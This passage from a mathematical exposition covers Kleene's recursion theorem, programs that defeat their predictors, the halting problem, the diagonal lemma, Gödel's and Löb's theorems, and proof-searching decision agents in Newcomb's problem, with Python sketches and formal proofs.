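The theorem also doesn't distinguish fixed points by their payoffs. Suppose an agent receives $10 if the forecast and the action are both 2, $1 if both are 1, and nothing if they differ. The best action is then to match the forecast. If F replaces each agent with the best reply to a forecast of that agent, the agent that always returns 1 and the agent that always returns 2 are both fixed points. Both satisfy φ_e = φ_{F(e)}, although the second earns ten times as much. To get the better agent, the builder has to add a rule for choosing among fixed points.

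### A program that defeats its predictor

Under `other`, an agent tries to take a different action from the one it takes. An agent can instead take a different action from the one somebody predicted, and then it may well halt.

Let P be a predictor, a program that takes the source code x of an agent and an observation y, and outputs 1 or 2 as its prediction of φ_x(y). Apply Kleene's theorem to the rule f(x, y) = 3 − P(x, y). The result is a program e with

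φ_e(y) = 3 − P(e, y).

The agent program computes its own text, runs the predictor on that text, and returns the action the predictor did not predict. Maimon (2018) calls this program SPITE in *Computational Theory of Biological Function I*, a preprint on mathematical biology with an appendix on unpredictable programs. The version below is for a crude predictor that searches the agent's text for the character 2.

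```python
predict = "lambda x, y: 2 if '2' in x else 1"
spite   = kleene(f"lambda x, y: 3 - ({predict})(x, y)")

eval(predict)(spite, 0)       # the prediction: 2
eval(spite)(0)                # the action: 1
```

This predictor is right about `lambda y: 1` and `lambda y: 2` but wrong about `spite`, whose text contains a 2 because it includes the predictor's code.

A better predictor fails in the same way if it is total. If P always outputs 1 or 2, then e returns an action on every input, and that action always differs from the prediction. So no computable predictor is both total and right about all programs. Even if P may output anything for programs that run forever, and has to be right only about programs that return an action, it is still wrong about e, because e always returns an action.

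A predictor that may run forever can avoid all mistakes. The universal program, which runs the agent and outputs its action, is one example. If P is the universal program, the equation for e becomes φ_e(y) = 3 − φ_e(y), and e is a fixed point of `other`, so e never acts and P never issues a prediction. The same happens with any predictor whose outputs are always correct, because e would contradict any prediction about itself. An agent that follows this rule of contradicting its predictor acts only if the predictor halts. Agents that search for proofs can use a related rule to contradict predictions about themselves.

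### The halting problem

The halting problem is the special case where the prediction is whether a program halts. Suppose H is a total program that outputs "halts" or "runs forever" for every program x and input y. Let the rule f(x, y) run forever if H(x, y) is "halts", and return 1 if H(x, y) is "runs forever". Kleene's theorem gives a program e that halts on y exactly when H(e, y) is "runs forever", so no such H can be right about every program.

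Both Keller and Finlayson (2025), in course notes also titled *The Recursion Theorem*, present the argument in this form for Turing machines. Keller reduces it to an equation in which an answer equals its own negation, and adds that a machine that never halts would satisfy it. But the machine in this argument must halt, because H always halts and the machine does little more than run H and reverse the answer.

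The program D from the earlier proof refutes H on only one input, the source code of D. The program e computes its own source code, so H is wrong about e on every input. The same method works for programs that take no input, such as `agent()` and `world()`.

Strachey (1965), in the letter *An impossible program*, called the result a well-known piece of folklore among programmers. He wrote that he had never seen a proof in print, though Alan Turing had once given him one verbally in a railway carriage on the way to a conference in 1953.

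### Predictors with a time limit

A real predictor has to stop. Suppose P runs the agent for at most t steps, then outputs the agent's action if the agent has produced one by then and 1 otherwise. P is total and correct about every agent that finishes within t steps.

The corresponding program e always returns 2, and P always predicts 1. To see why, suppose e finished after k steps, with k no greater than t. Before finishing, e has to run P on its own text, and P would then have to simulate all k steps of e, which takes at least k steps. But e also has to compute its own text and do the subtraction, so it would need more than k steps in total. This is a contradiction, so e is still running when the time limit expires. P therefore outputs 1, and e returns 3 − 1 = 2.

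Maimon observes that the program e is slightly longer than the predictor and takes a little more time to run. He concludes that, for large enough t, if a predictor has time t, there are programs with time t + C that it can't predict, where C is a constant.

A second predictor with a longer limit can simulate e to the end and predict its action correctly. The builder can then write a new program that contains the second predictor, and so on. For each total predictor there is a program that defeats it, but no single program that halts can defeat all predictors. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has to be right only about the agent that faces the boxes. The argument rules out such a predictor only if that agent can run the predictor's whole computation and still have time to act.

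*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves similar facts about sequences of symbols. Every computable sequence has a predictor that can learn to predict it and need not be much more complex than the sequence. But for every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it can't predict at all. The program for this sequence runs the predictor on the symbols so far and then outputs a symbol other than the one predicted. The program doesn't need a recursion theorem to get its own source code, because the predictor takes only past outputs as input, and the program can store those.

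In the talk *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard considers predictors and evaders that must work within given time limits. Some predictor can learn to predict all the evaders in such a class, and some evader can learn to evade all the predictors in such a class. Hibbard therefore describes the contest as an arms race in computing resources.

### Predictors that use random numbers

A predictor could also toss a coin. If P predicts action 1 with probability q, and the agent runs its own copy of P and does the opposite, then the agent takes action 1 with probability 1 − q. The two probabilities are equal when q = 1/2, so the equation q = 1 − q has a solution even though the corresponding equation a = 3 − a has none among the actions.

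Maimon proves a general version for agents that return an answer of fixed length and halt with probability 1. Such an agent may call the predictor any number of times, with any inputs. If it uses only the predictor's answers, some random process in the role of P always makes predictions with the same distribution as the agent's answers. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a set of probability distributions like the one here to itself has a fixed point. The result is modest because Maimon requires only the distributions to match. In the example with two actions, if the predictor and the agent toss separate coins, the prediction is right only half the time.

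An agent that has the predictor's source code does not need to toss coins. It can run the predictor on every possible string of random bits, count how often each prediction comes up, and return the action predicted less often. This agent is deterministic, and the predictor is wrong about it with probability at least 1/2 − ε, where the builder can make ε as small as desired. So random numbers do not give a computable predictor any substantial advantage over guessing. However, the agent takes very long to run. If the predictor runs for N steps, it can use up to N random bits, so the agent has to try about 2^N strings at N steps each. Maimon expects that a much faster method exists but does not know one.

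### Transformations without a fixed point

Rogers's theorem also implies that no program computes a total transformation without a fixed point. This gives a quick proof that many questions about agents have no general test.

Suppose, for example, that a program could determine for every agent whether it ever returns action 2. Define F(x) as the agent that always returns 1 if x ever returns 2, and as the agent that always returns 2 if x never does. This program would make F computable. But x and F(x) always behave differently, because exactly one of them ever returns 2. So F has no fixed point, and no such program can exist.

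The same argument proves Rice's theorem, which covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The transformation sends every program with the property to a fixed program without it, and every program without the property to a fixed program with it. Higuchi points out that the theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether the source code contains the character 2, which a program can easily check.

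Keller gives another application, taken from Sipser. Call a program *minimal* if no shorter program computes the same function. Suppose some program could list all the minimal programs and nothing else. Let F(x) be the first program on the list that is longer than x. There are infinitely many minimal programs, so F is total and has a fixed point e. Then e behaves like F(e) but is shorter, so F(e) is not minimal, even though it is on the list. Therefore no program can produce this list.

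The transformation F in the example about action 2 is a well-defined function, although no program computes it. Each agent either returns 2 on some input or never does, so F(x) always exists. Transformations without fixed points therefore exist, and a programmer who had a test for halting could compute this one. Given an agent x, the programmer would write a program that runs x on all inputs in parallel and halts once x outputs 2, then use the test to find out whether that program halts.

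Marat Arslanov showed that weaker information is not enough when it comes from a set whose members a program can list one after another, as it can list all the programs that halt. Suppose a program can look up whether any given number belongs to such a set. Arslanov's criterion states that this program can compute a transformation without fixed points only if the set also lets it solve the halting problem.

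But a builder can no longer compute the fixed point from the transformation, which was possible with `rogers`. *The noneffectivity of Arslanov's completeness criterion and related theorems* (2018) explains that the proof produces only an infinite list of programs, at least one of which is a fixed point. The theorem also needs the condition that a program can list the set. Terwijn notes that some other sets contain strictly less information than a solution to the halting problem, yet one can still use them to compute a transformation without fixed points.

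## Writing a sentence that speaks of itself inside a proof system

Kleene's theorem gives an agent its own source code, but the agent may still not know what that code will do. Running the code to find out can start an endless regress. The agent could instead search for a proof about its own output and act once it finds one. Its action then depends on which statements about the agent are provable.

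Two small programs show how this works. The function `proves(p, A)` checks whether the number p encodes a correct proof of the statement A from a fixed set of axioms. Each program goes through all the numbers in turn.

```python
def confirm():
    for p in count():
        if proves(p, "confirm() halts"):
            return 1

def refute():
    for p in count():
        if proves(p, "refute() never halts"):
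            return 1
```

Kleene's theorem lets us replace the names in the quoted statements with the programs' source code. Neither program runs itself, so there is no regress of the earlier kind. But it is hard to see whether `confirm` halts. If a proof that it halts exists, it finds the proof and halts; otherwise it searches forever, and both possibilities look consistent.

Let H be the statement that `confirm` halts. The code makes H true exactly when H is provable. *New report* (2015), which introduces a technical note by Patrick LaVictoire at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this as the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe. Finding out whether `confirm` halts requires reasoning inside the axiom system about what that system proves. The argument needs one more self-referential statement, which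 comes from logic rather than from the program.

### Peano arithmetic and the statement □A

*Peano arithmetic*, or PA, is a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its formulas use 0, addition, multiplication, equality and the usual logical symbols: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if ... then", ↔ for "exactly when", ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is". Some axioms state simple facts such as x + 0 = x. The others state the principle of induction, once for each formula A(x):

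A(0) ∧ ∀x (A(x) → A(x + 1)) → ∀x A(x).

A *sentence* is a formula without free variables, so it is either true or false. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. PA ⊢ A means that PA proves A.

Formulas and proofs are texts, so they have codes, just as programs do. We write ⌜A⌝ for the code of A. A program can check proofs, and PA has a formula for every computable relation, so it has a formula Proof(p, x) for "p is the code of a proof of the formula with code x". The sentence □A is short for ∃p Proof(p, ⌜A⌝), which means that A is provable in PA. □A is itself a sentence about whole numbers, and PA may or may not prove it.

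In *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem*, Smith says a formula *expresses* a relation if it is true of exactly the numbers that stand in that relation, and *captures* it if the theory also proves every correct instance and refutes every incorrect one. PA captures the relation Proof because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. PA can express provability but not capture it. If A has no proof, ¬□A is true, but there may be no finite calculation that shows this.

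Most of what follows needs only three facts about □, which Martin Löb isolated in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states them this way.

1. If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
2. PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

The first condition means that PA can verify any proof that exists. The second lets PA combine proofs, and the third is a version of the first that PA proves. The list does not include □A → A, "if A is provable, then A". Everything PA proves is true of the whole numbers, but PA can prove □A → A only for certain sentences A.

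### The diagonal lemma

The *diagonal lemma* states that for every formula P(x) of arithmetic with one free variable there is a sentence G such that

PA ⊢ G ↔ P(⌜G⌝).

Gödel constructed such a sentence in 1931 for one choice of P, "x is not provable". *Proof of the Diagonal Lemma in Logic* (2020) points out that he did not state the general result as a lemma or theorem. Gaifman (2004), in *Logic and Computation Seminar*, credits Rudolf Carnap with the first general statement, in 1934.

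The construction is easier to follow with texts than with numbers. The function `diag` below takes a text containing the letter x and replaces the x with a quoted copy of the whole text.

```python
def diag(t):
    return t.replace("x", repr(t))

G = diag("P(diag(x))")    # the text  P(diag('P(diag(x))'))
```

The text G applies P to the value of `diag('P(diag(x))')`, which is G itself. For example, if P tests whether a text has 21 characters, G evaluates to `True`, because G has 21 characters.

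In arithmetic, codes replace quoted texts. PA has no symbol for `diag`, so the proof uses a formula for substitution. The steps below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*.

1. Let Sub(x, a, y) be a formula that captures the relation "putting the number a in place of the variable in the formula with code x gives the formula with code y".
2. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y [Sub(x, x, y) ∧ P(y)]. It is true of the code of a formula when putting that code into the formula itself gives a sentence with the property P.
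3. Let k be the code of B(x), and let G be the sentence B(k).
4. Let m be the code of G. Putting k into the formula with code k gives G, and PA can check this calculation, so PA ⊢ ∀y [Sub(k, k, y) ↔ y = m].
5. By the definition of B, G is the sentence ∃y [Sub(k, k, y) ∧ P(y)]. By step 4, PA proves that this is equivalent to ∃y [y = m ∧ P(y)], and so to P(m), which is P(⌜G⌝).

The proof needs very little arithmetic. *Exercises for Mathematical Logic* (2026) states the lemma for Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker theory without the induction axioms.

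### Comparison with Kleene's proof

Both proofs substitute a text into itself and then apply the result to its own code.

| Kleene's theorem | Diagonal lemma |
|---|---|
| a program x that still lacks its first input | a formula with a free variable, whose code is x |
| s(x, x) | the sentence y for which Sub(x, x, y) holds |
| the computable rule f | the formula P |
| d, where φ_d(x, y) = f(s(x, x), y) | B(x) |
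| e = s(d, d) | G = B(k) |
| φ_e(y) = f(e, y) | PA ⊢ G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) |

Step 4 of the lemma has no counterpart in Kleene's proof because the program e carries out the substitution when it runs. A sentence does not run, so PA must prove what the substitution produces.

Kleene's theorem requires the rule f to be computable, but the diagonal lemma works for any property P that arithmetic can express, including "x is not provable", which no program can decide.

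Kleene's theorem gives a program with a certain behaviour, whereas the lemma gives a sentence G and a proof that G is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝). The lemma does not determine whether G is true or whether PA can prove it. A program can satisfy a contradictory rule by never returning a value, as `other` did, but a sentence must be either true or false.

The lemma also fits the second reading of Cantor's table. *On fixed points, diagonalization, and self-reference* (Buldt 2016) makes each row a formula and each column the code of a formula, so each entry is a sentence. Applying P to the codes of the diagonal entries gives another row, up to provable equivalence, and the fixed point is the entry where that row crosses the diagonal. *Naming and diagonalization, from Cantor to Gödel to Kleene* derives both the lemma and Kleene's theorem from one general theorem about functions whose names are among their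 own possible inputs.

Buldt doubts that the lemma involves self-reference at all. The lemma proves an equivalence, and equivalent sentences can be about different things. For instance, PA proves both 0 = 0 and □(0 = 0), so 0 = 0 satisfies G ↔ □G even though it is only about the number 0. The sentence G from the proof is a better candidate for self-reference, because it contains a description that only its own code fits. Some logicians consider this enough to call G self-referential, but Buldt replies that there is still no good theory of when a sentence refers to itself. The theorems below don't depend on whether G refers to itself, because their proofs use only the equivalence.

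### Gödel's sentence and consistency

With "x is not provable" as P, the lemma gives a sentence G with

PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

If PA proves G, then it proves □G by condition 1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so PA is inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. Then ¬□G is true, and so is G. PA does not prove ¬G either, since it would then prove the false sentence □G.

The last step assumes that PA does not prove such false sentences. Smith notes that Gödel's paper contains two versions of the theorem. The informal one assumes that every provable sentence is true. The official one assumes only *ω-consistency*, which means that there is no formula A for which the theory proves all of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, and also proves that A fails for some number.

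We can write G without any self-reference. Let ⊥ be a sentence that is plainly false, such as 0 = 1. Then ¬□⊥ states that PA is consistent, and PA proves that G is equivalent to it:

- If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including G. So □⊥ implies □G, which is ¬G.
- Conversely, ¬G is equivalent to □G, which implies □□G by condition 3. PA also proves G → ¬□G, so □G implies □¬□G by conditions 1 and 2. Together, □□G and □¬□G give □⊥.

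Therefore PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□⊥. If PA is consistent, it does not prove G, so it does not prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952, Leon Henkin asked about the opposite equivalence, G ↔ □G. He wanted to know whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. The same question applies to the program `confirm`, because its code gives H ↔ □H.

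*Löb's theorem* answers it: if PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A. So PA can prove "if A is provable, then A" only when it can already prove A.

The idea of Löb's proof comes from a paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then Santa Claus exists, because the sentence says that he exists if it is true. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is what the sentence claims, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable" and "Santa Claus exists" with an arbitrary sentence A.

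Assume PA ⊢ □A → A. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then A" gives a sentence L with PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A). PA then proves each of the following.

1. L → (□L → A), from the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → A)), by condition 1.
3. □L → □(□L → A), by condition 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □A), by condition 2 again.
5. □L → □□L, by condition 3.
6. □L → □A, from steps 4 and 5.
7. □L → A, from step 6 and the assumption □A → A.
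8. L, from step 7 and the equivalence.
9. □L, from step 8 by condition 1.
10. A, from steps 7 and 9.

The paradox needs the principle "if a sentence is true, then it holds" for every sentence. Löb's proof uses the corresponding principle for provability, "if a sentence is provable, then it holds", only for A, and only once, in step 7.

*Exercises for Mathematical Logic* suggests a shorter proof that uses the second incompleteness theorem. If PA proves □A → A, then PA + ¬A, the theory obtained by adding ¬A to the axioms of PA, proves ¬□A. PA proves A exactly when PA + ¬A is inconsistent, so ¬□A amounts to the statement that PA + ¬A is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So PA + ¬A is inconsistent, and PA proves A.

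PA proves □H → H, because if a proof of H exists, the search will find it and the program will halt. This follows from the program's code, without assuming that whatever PA proves is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves H, so `confirm` eventually finds a proof and returns 1. Programs that look for proofs of one another's cooperation rely on the same step.

Many readers find the sentence L hard to grasp. *Open technical problem* asks for a proof of Löb's theorem that refers to itself as a whole, the way a document can, without using a sentence like L. It does so because the theorem shows how agents can reason about each other without simulating each other.

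### Proving Löb's theorem from quines

The sentence L serves as a quine in the proof. *Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) turns this into a construction with programs. It uses a standard correspondence between logic and programming, in which a statement corresponds to a data type and a proof of the statement corresponds to a program that halts and returns data of that type. □X corresponds to the type of source codes for programs that halt and return data of type X. A program of type □X → X is an interpreter, because it takes one of these source codes and returns the result of running it.

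The main proof assumes that the language has quines for types. This means that for any description of a type that mentions a source code, some type must fit the description when that source code is the type's own. One such type, L, is interchangeable with the type of functions from □L to X. Suppose we have an interpreter f of type □X → X.

1. Quoting the code for the exchange between L and □L → X gives a function that turns any source code for L into a source code for X. This corresponds to step 6 above.
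2. Running f on the result gives a function from □L to X, as in step 7.
3. By the exchange, this function also counts as data of type L. Call it l.
4. Applying l to its own source code gives data of type X.

The proof takes about a hundred lines in Agda, a programming language that also checks proofs. Gross and colleagues compare the assumption about quines to a Python program that reads its own source file, since the language supplies the self-reference.

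They also outline a version that builds the quine from a template, assuming only that the language can quote code. Giving the template a type is difficult because it has a gap for another template, which has a gap for another, and so on, so the type would be infinitely long. They avoid this by hiding the type of the gap in a kind of box. The usual proof in arithmetic does not have this problem, because all codes there are numbers.

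The construction explains an earlier result about languages in which every program halts. If such a language satisfies Löb's theorem and has an interpreter for every type, it must have a program of every type, including the empty type. But the empty type contains no data for a halting program to return, so the language cannot have all these interpreters. Every program in Fω halts, and Fω has a self-interpreter, but Gross and colleagues report that this interpreter represents types differently, so their theorem doesn't apply to it.

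### The four equations

The equation G ↔ ¬□G has the solution ¬□⊥. Every solution of G ↔ □G is provable, so it is equivalent to ⊤, a plain truth such as 0 = 0. Two more equations have ¬G inside the box.

Suppose that PA ⊢ G ↔ □¬G, and let N be ¬G. Negating both sides gives N ↔ ¬□N, so N is a Gödel sentence and is equivalent to ¬□⊥. Therefore G is equivalent to □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent.

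If instead PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□¬G, the same substitution, N for ¬G, gives N ↔ □N. By Löb's theorem PA proves N, so it refutes G, and G is provably equivalent to ⊥.

Buldt names each kind of equation after a logician. (Rogers's name here does not refer to his theorem about transformations of programs.)

| Equation | Name | Solution | An example of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ↔ ¬□G | Gödel | ¬□⊥, PA is consistent | `refute` never halts |
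| G ↔ □G | Henkin | ⊤, a truth | `confirm` halts |
| G ↔ □¬G | Jeroslow | □⊥, PA is inconsistent | `refute` halts |
| G ↔ ¬□¬G | Rogers | ⊥, a falsehood | `confirm` never halts |

The two programs provide examples for all four equations. If PA is consistent, `refute` never halts. To halt, it would have to find a PA proof that it never halts, but its finite computation would then give a PA proof that it does halt, so PA would be inconsistent. But then PA can't prove that `refute` never halts, because this is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

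### Why the solutions are unique

Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved a theorem about such equations in 1975. Suppose the right-hand side of an equation for G uses only logical connectives, □ and possibly some other sentences, and G occurs only inside □. Then some sentence without self-reference, built from the same other sentences, solves the equation. A program can compute this solution from the equation, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, calls the theorem the most striking application of modal logic (the logic of operators such as □) to the study of provability.

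When the equation contains no other sentences, a small calculation solves it. Each sentence built from ⊥, the connectives and □ gets a truth value at each of the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. The sentence ⊥ is false at every level, and the connectives work as usual within a level. The sentence □A is true at a level when A is true at all lower levels, so it is always true at level 0, which has no levels below it. Theorems by Krister Segerberg (1971) and Robert Solovay (1976), both described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, together imply that PA proves two of these sentences equivalent exactly when they have the same value at every level.

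| Equation | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ↔ ¬□G | false | true | true | true |
| G ↔ □G | true | true | true | true |
| G ↔ □¬G | true | false | false | false |
| G ↔ ¬□¬G | false | false | false | false |

In the first row, □G is true at level 0, so G is false there. Then □G is false at every higher level, so G is true at all of them. The sentence ¬□⊥ has the same values.

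When G occurs only inside □, its value at each level depends only on its values at lower levels. The equation therefore fixes every value in turn, starting from level 0, just as the definition of the factorial fixes each value from the one before. So the equation can't have two different solutions.

A solution exists because G's value eventually stops changing as the level rises. Each sentence □A can change only once, from true to false, and the equation contains only finitely many boxes. The sentence □⊥ is true only at level 0, □□⊥ only at levels 0 and 1, and so on. Combinations of these sentences give every pattern of values that eventually stops changing, including G's. For example, G ↔ ¬□□G makes G false at levels 0 and 1 and true from level 2 on, so its solution is ¬□□⊥.

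The theorem also applies to the sentence L from Löb's proof, which satisfies L ↔ (□L → A) for another sentence A. The solution is □A → A, which does not contain L. In this sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem shows that self-reference is not really necessary.

This result is stronger than Rogers's theorem, where a transformation can have fixed points that behave quite differently. If an agent's rule refers to itself only through □, each sentence the rule defines has only one possible truth value. The result does not extend to every formula of arithmetic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it fails when the logic of □ is extended in the usual way with quantifiers such as ∀.

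### Tarski's theorem

The theorem requires G to be inside □ because otherwise an equation can have more than one solution, or none. Every sentence solves G ↔ G, and in a consistent theory no sentence solves G ↔ ¬G. Both equations relate the value of G at a level to its value at that same level, as `same` and `other` did with the inputs of a program.

The diagonal lemma applies to every formula P(x). If some formula P made P(⌜A⌝) equivalent to ¬A for every sentence A, the lemma would produce a sentence G with G ↔ ¬G, and PA would be inconsistent. Such a P would express "x is the code of a false sentence". *Tarski's theorem* states that arithmetic has no such formula, and no formula for truth either.

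To prove this, suppose that some formula Tr(x) satisfied PA ⊢ Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. Applying the lemma to ¬Tr(x) gives a sentence G with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬Tr(⌜G⌝). By the assumption, PA ⊢ Tr(⌜G⌝) ↔ G, so PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬G and PA is inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, every candidate for Tr fails for at least one sentence, which the lemma shows how to construct.

Smith presents a version of Tarski's 1933 argument that uses truth in place of provability. The argument shows that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the true sentences. Since Prov(x) is a formula of arithmetic, truth and provability in PA must be different properties.

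The same construction fails in another way with programs. Gross and colleagues write a Python-like function that builds the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then X" from a template and a function for □. It returns the sentence, because □ only needs the sentence's code. They then replace □ with an evaluator to get "if this sentence is true, then X". Now the function never returns, because it has to evaluate the sentence it is still building.

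## Closing a decision problem into a single agent program

An agent that acts on proofs about its own output doesn't have to run its own code. A builder can therefore write an agent for a decision problem whose payoff depends on the output of the agent's program. The construction has three steps.

1. Write the world program with a gap for the agent's source code.
2. Write the agent's rule as a function of two texts, the agent's and the world's.
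3. Apply Kleene's theorem, so that the rule receives the agent's own text.

In Newcomb's problem, action 1 is to take only the closed box and action 2 is to take both. The function below puts an agent's source code into the gap and returns the text of the complete world program.

```python
def newcomb(x):               # x is the agent's source code
    return f"""(lambda agent: (0 if agent(0) == 2 else 1_000_000)
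                            + (1_000 if agent(0) == 2 else 0))({x})"""
```

eval(newcomb("lambda y: 1"))    # gives 1000000
eval(newcomb("lambda y: 2"))    # gives 1000
```

Agents built with the translator `kleene` expect an input y, so the world program gives them 0, which they ignore.

The world program contains the agent's full source code, so the agent cannot also contain the world program's full source code. But the agent can compute the world program's source code by applying `newcomb` to its own, so a single use of Kleene's theorem is enough to obtain both.

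```python
def rule(x, y):
    w = newcomb(x)
    ...                           # choose an action by examining x and w

agent_code = kleene(rule_text)    # rule_text is the source code of rule
world_code = newcomb(agent_code)
```

This construction works with any computable rule, but a rule that runs `w` leads to an endless regress. A rule could instead put the constant agents `lambda y: 1` and `lambda y: 2` into the gap and compare the payoffs. That works here, but it would not account for a predictor that runs a differently written copy of the agent.

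### Searching for proofs about payoffs

Slepnev's agent from *What a reduction of “could” could look like* uses a more general rule. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "agent() == A implies world() == U", then returns the action A from the theorem with the largest U.

```python
def rule(x, y):
    w = newcomb(x)
    found = []
    for p in range(LIMIT):               # every proof up to the length limit
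        found += payoffs(p, x, w)
    return max(found)[1]
```

If p encodes a correct proof that w returns U whenever x returns A, `payoffs` returns `[(U, A)]`. Otherwise it returns an empty list. The last line selects the pair with the largest U and returns its action.

In Newcomb's problem, two of these theorems are "agent() == 1 implies world() == 1,000,000" and "agent() == 2 implies world() == 1,000". Both follow from the world program alone, without reference to the agent's code, so their proofs are short. The agent finds the proofs, compares 1,000,000 with 1,000, and returns 1.

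The agent halts because there are only finitely many proofs up to the limit, and checking each one takes finitely many steps. Its definition is circular only in that the statements it tries to prove mention its own source code. It never simulates that code or the world program.

The reason the agent can trust what it finds is harder to see. The agent is a deterministic program that returns 1, so "agent() == 2" is false. An implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion, so "agent() == 2 implies world() == 1,000,000,000" is true. If the search found a proof of this implication, the agent would take both boxes.

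Slepnev answers that if the largest U came from a theorem about action A, the agent returns A and so makes the theorem's premise true. If PA is consistent, the conclusion is also true, and the agent receives exactly U. This is because both programs halt and PA can prove what they return, so a false theorem about them would make PA inconsistent. The agent has already found a proof of 1,000,000 for action 1, so U is at least 1,000,000, and in this world only action 1 yields that much. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* uses the same argument for an agent that looks for lower bounds, "world() is at least U", instead of exact payoffs.

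A comment under Slepnev's post explains why the action the agent does not take has only one provable payoff. Suppose PA proved both that action 2 leads to 1,000 and that it leads to 0. The world program cannot return both numbers, so PA would prove that `agent()` does not return 2. From this PA could prove that action 2 leads to 2,000,000 or any other amount. If the length limit left room for such a proof, the agent would find it and return 2. PA could then also prove that the agent returns 2, by following the agent's computation, so PA would be inconsistent.

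The agent cannot use this reasoning to prove that it returns 1, and therefore not 2, because, as another comment points out, the reasoning assumes that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. PA does have a proof that the agent returns 1, because the agent halts, but that proof traces the entire search and is too long for the search to find.

The agent needs implications that are provable, not just true. In another commenter's example, action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. Suppose a faulty adviser tells the agent that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and action 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent takes action 2 and receives 5. Both implications are then true, the first only because the agent did not take action 1. But by relying on them, the agent received 995 less than it could have.

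### A formula that acts as an agent

Slepnev later called the length limit a "magic constant", because nobody can derive it from the world program alone. An agent that is a formula of arithmetic needs no limit, because a formula can express that a proof exists, and this requires no search.

The smallest example comes from Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, a set of slides. Somebody offers the agent chocolate. The sentence A is true if the agent accepts, and U is true if it gets the chocolate:

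U ↔ A  
A ↔ □(A → U).

The second line makes the agent accept exactly when PA proves that accepting leads to chocolate. Substituting A for U turns the two lines into one equation for A, and the diagonal lemma gives a solution. PA proves A → U from the first line, so □(A → U) is true. A is therefore true by the second line, and U is true by the first.

Now suppose that the agent gets the chocolate only if it refuses, so that U ↔ ¬A. Then A → U is equivalent to ¬A, and the agent's equation becomes A ↔ □¬A. This is Jeroslow's equation from the previous section, whose solution is □⊥. If PA is consistent, A is false, so the agent refuses and gets the chocolate. PA cannot prove that the agent refuses, because it would then prove its own consistency.

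*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan, 2012) extends this to numerical payoffs. Let A be the agent's action, 1 or 2, and U its payoff. The first of these clauses that applies determines the action.

1. If □(A = 1), then A = 2.
2. If □(A = 2), then A = 1.
3. If there are numbers p > q such that PA proves both A = 1 → U = p and A = 2 → U = q, then A = 1.
4. Otherwise, A = 2.

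Clause 3 compares payoffs, much as Slepnev's program does. The two clauses before it make the agent do the opposite of whatever PA proves it does, which Slepnev calls "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proved that A = 2, it would also prove every statement of the form A = 1 → U = p, and without the first two clauses, clause 3 would then compare meaningless numbers.

The definition is circular because A appears in its own clauses, but only inside statements about what PA proves. These statements use the code of A, so replacing that code with a variable x gives an ordinary formula about whatever agent has code x. A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with inputs then gives a formula A that PA proves equivalent to this one with ⌜A⌝ in place of x. Nisan also makes the code of the world an input, so the same agent formula works for every world.

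Nobody can run this agent, since no program can determine in general whether PA proves a statement. Nisan at first called a step of the construction computable, then corrected this. If a program computed the action and always halted, PA could prove which action it returned, but PA never proves which action the agent takes.

To see this, suppose first that PA proves A = 1. Then PA proves □(A = 1), so by clause 1 it proves A = 2, which makes PA inconsistent.

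Suppose instead that PA proves A = 2. Then PA also proves □(A = 2). By clause 2, the agent would then take action 1 unless clause 1 had already applied. Since PA proves A = 2, it must also prove that clause 1 applies, which means □(A = 1). From □(A = 1) and □(A = 2), PA derives □⊥, so it proves its own inconsistency. This does not immediately make PA inconsistent, since a consistent theory can prove false statements about itself.

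Nisan therefore assumes that PA + ¬□⊥, which is PA with its own consistency added as an axiom, is consistent. This is slightly stronger than assuming that PA is consistent, but it follows if everything PA proves is true. Under this assumption, clauses 1 and 2 never apply.

Nisan proves that when the world yields p for action 1 and q for action 2, the agent takes action 1 exactly when p is greater than q.

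If p > q, PA proves both payoffs from the definition of the world, so clause 3 applies and the agent takes action 1. If p ≤ q, clause 3 could apply only if PA proved a wrong payoff for one of the actions. PA would also prove the right payoff for that action, and hence that the agent does not take it. Since there are only two actions, PA would then have proved which one the agent takes, and this is impossible. So clause 4 applies, and the agent takes action 2.

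The third clause requires a proof of the exact payoff of each action, which PA can't always provide. A commenter on Nisan's post proposes a weaker condition, that for some number r the payoff is provably at least r for action 1 and at most r for action 2.

### A proof that makes itself true

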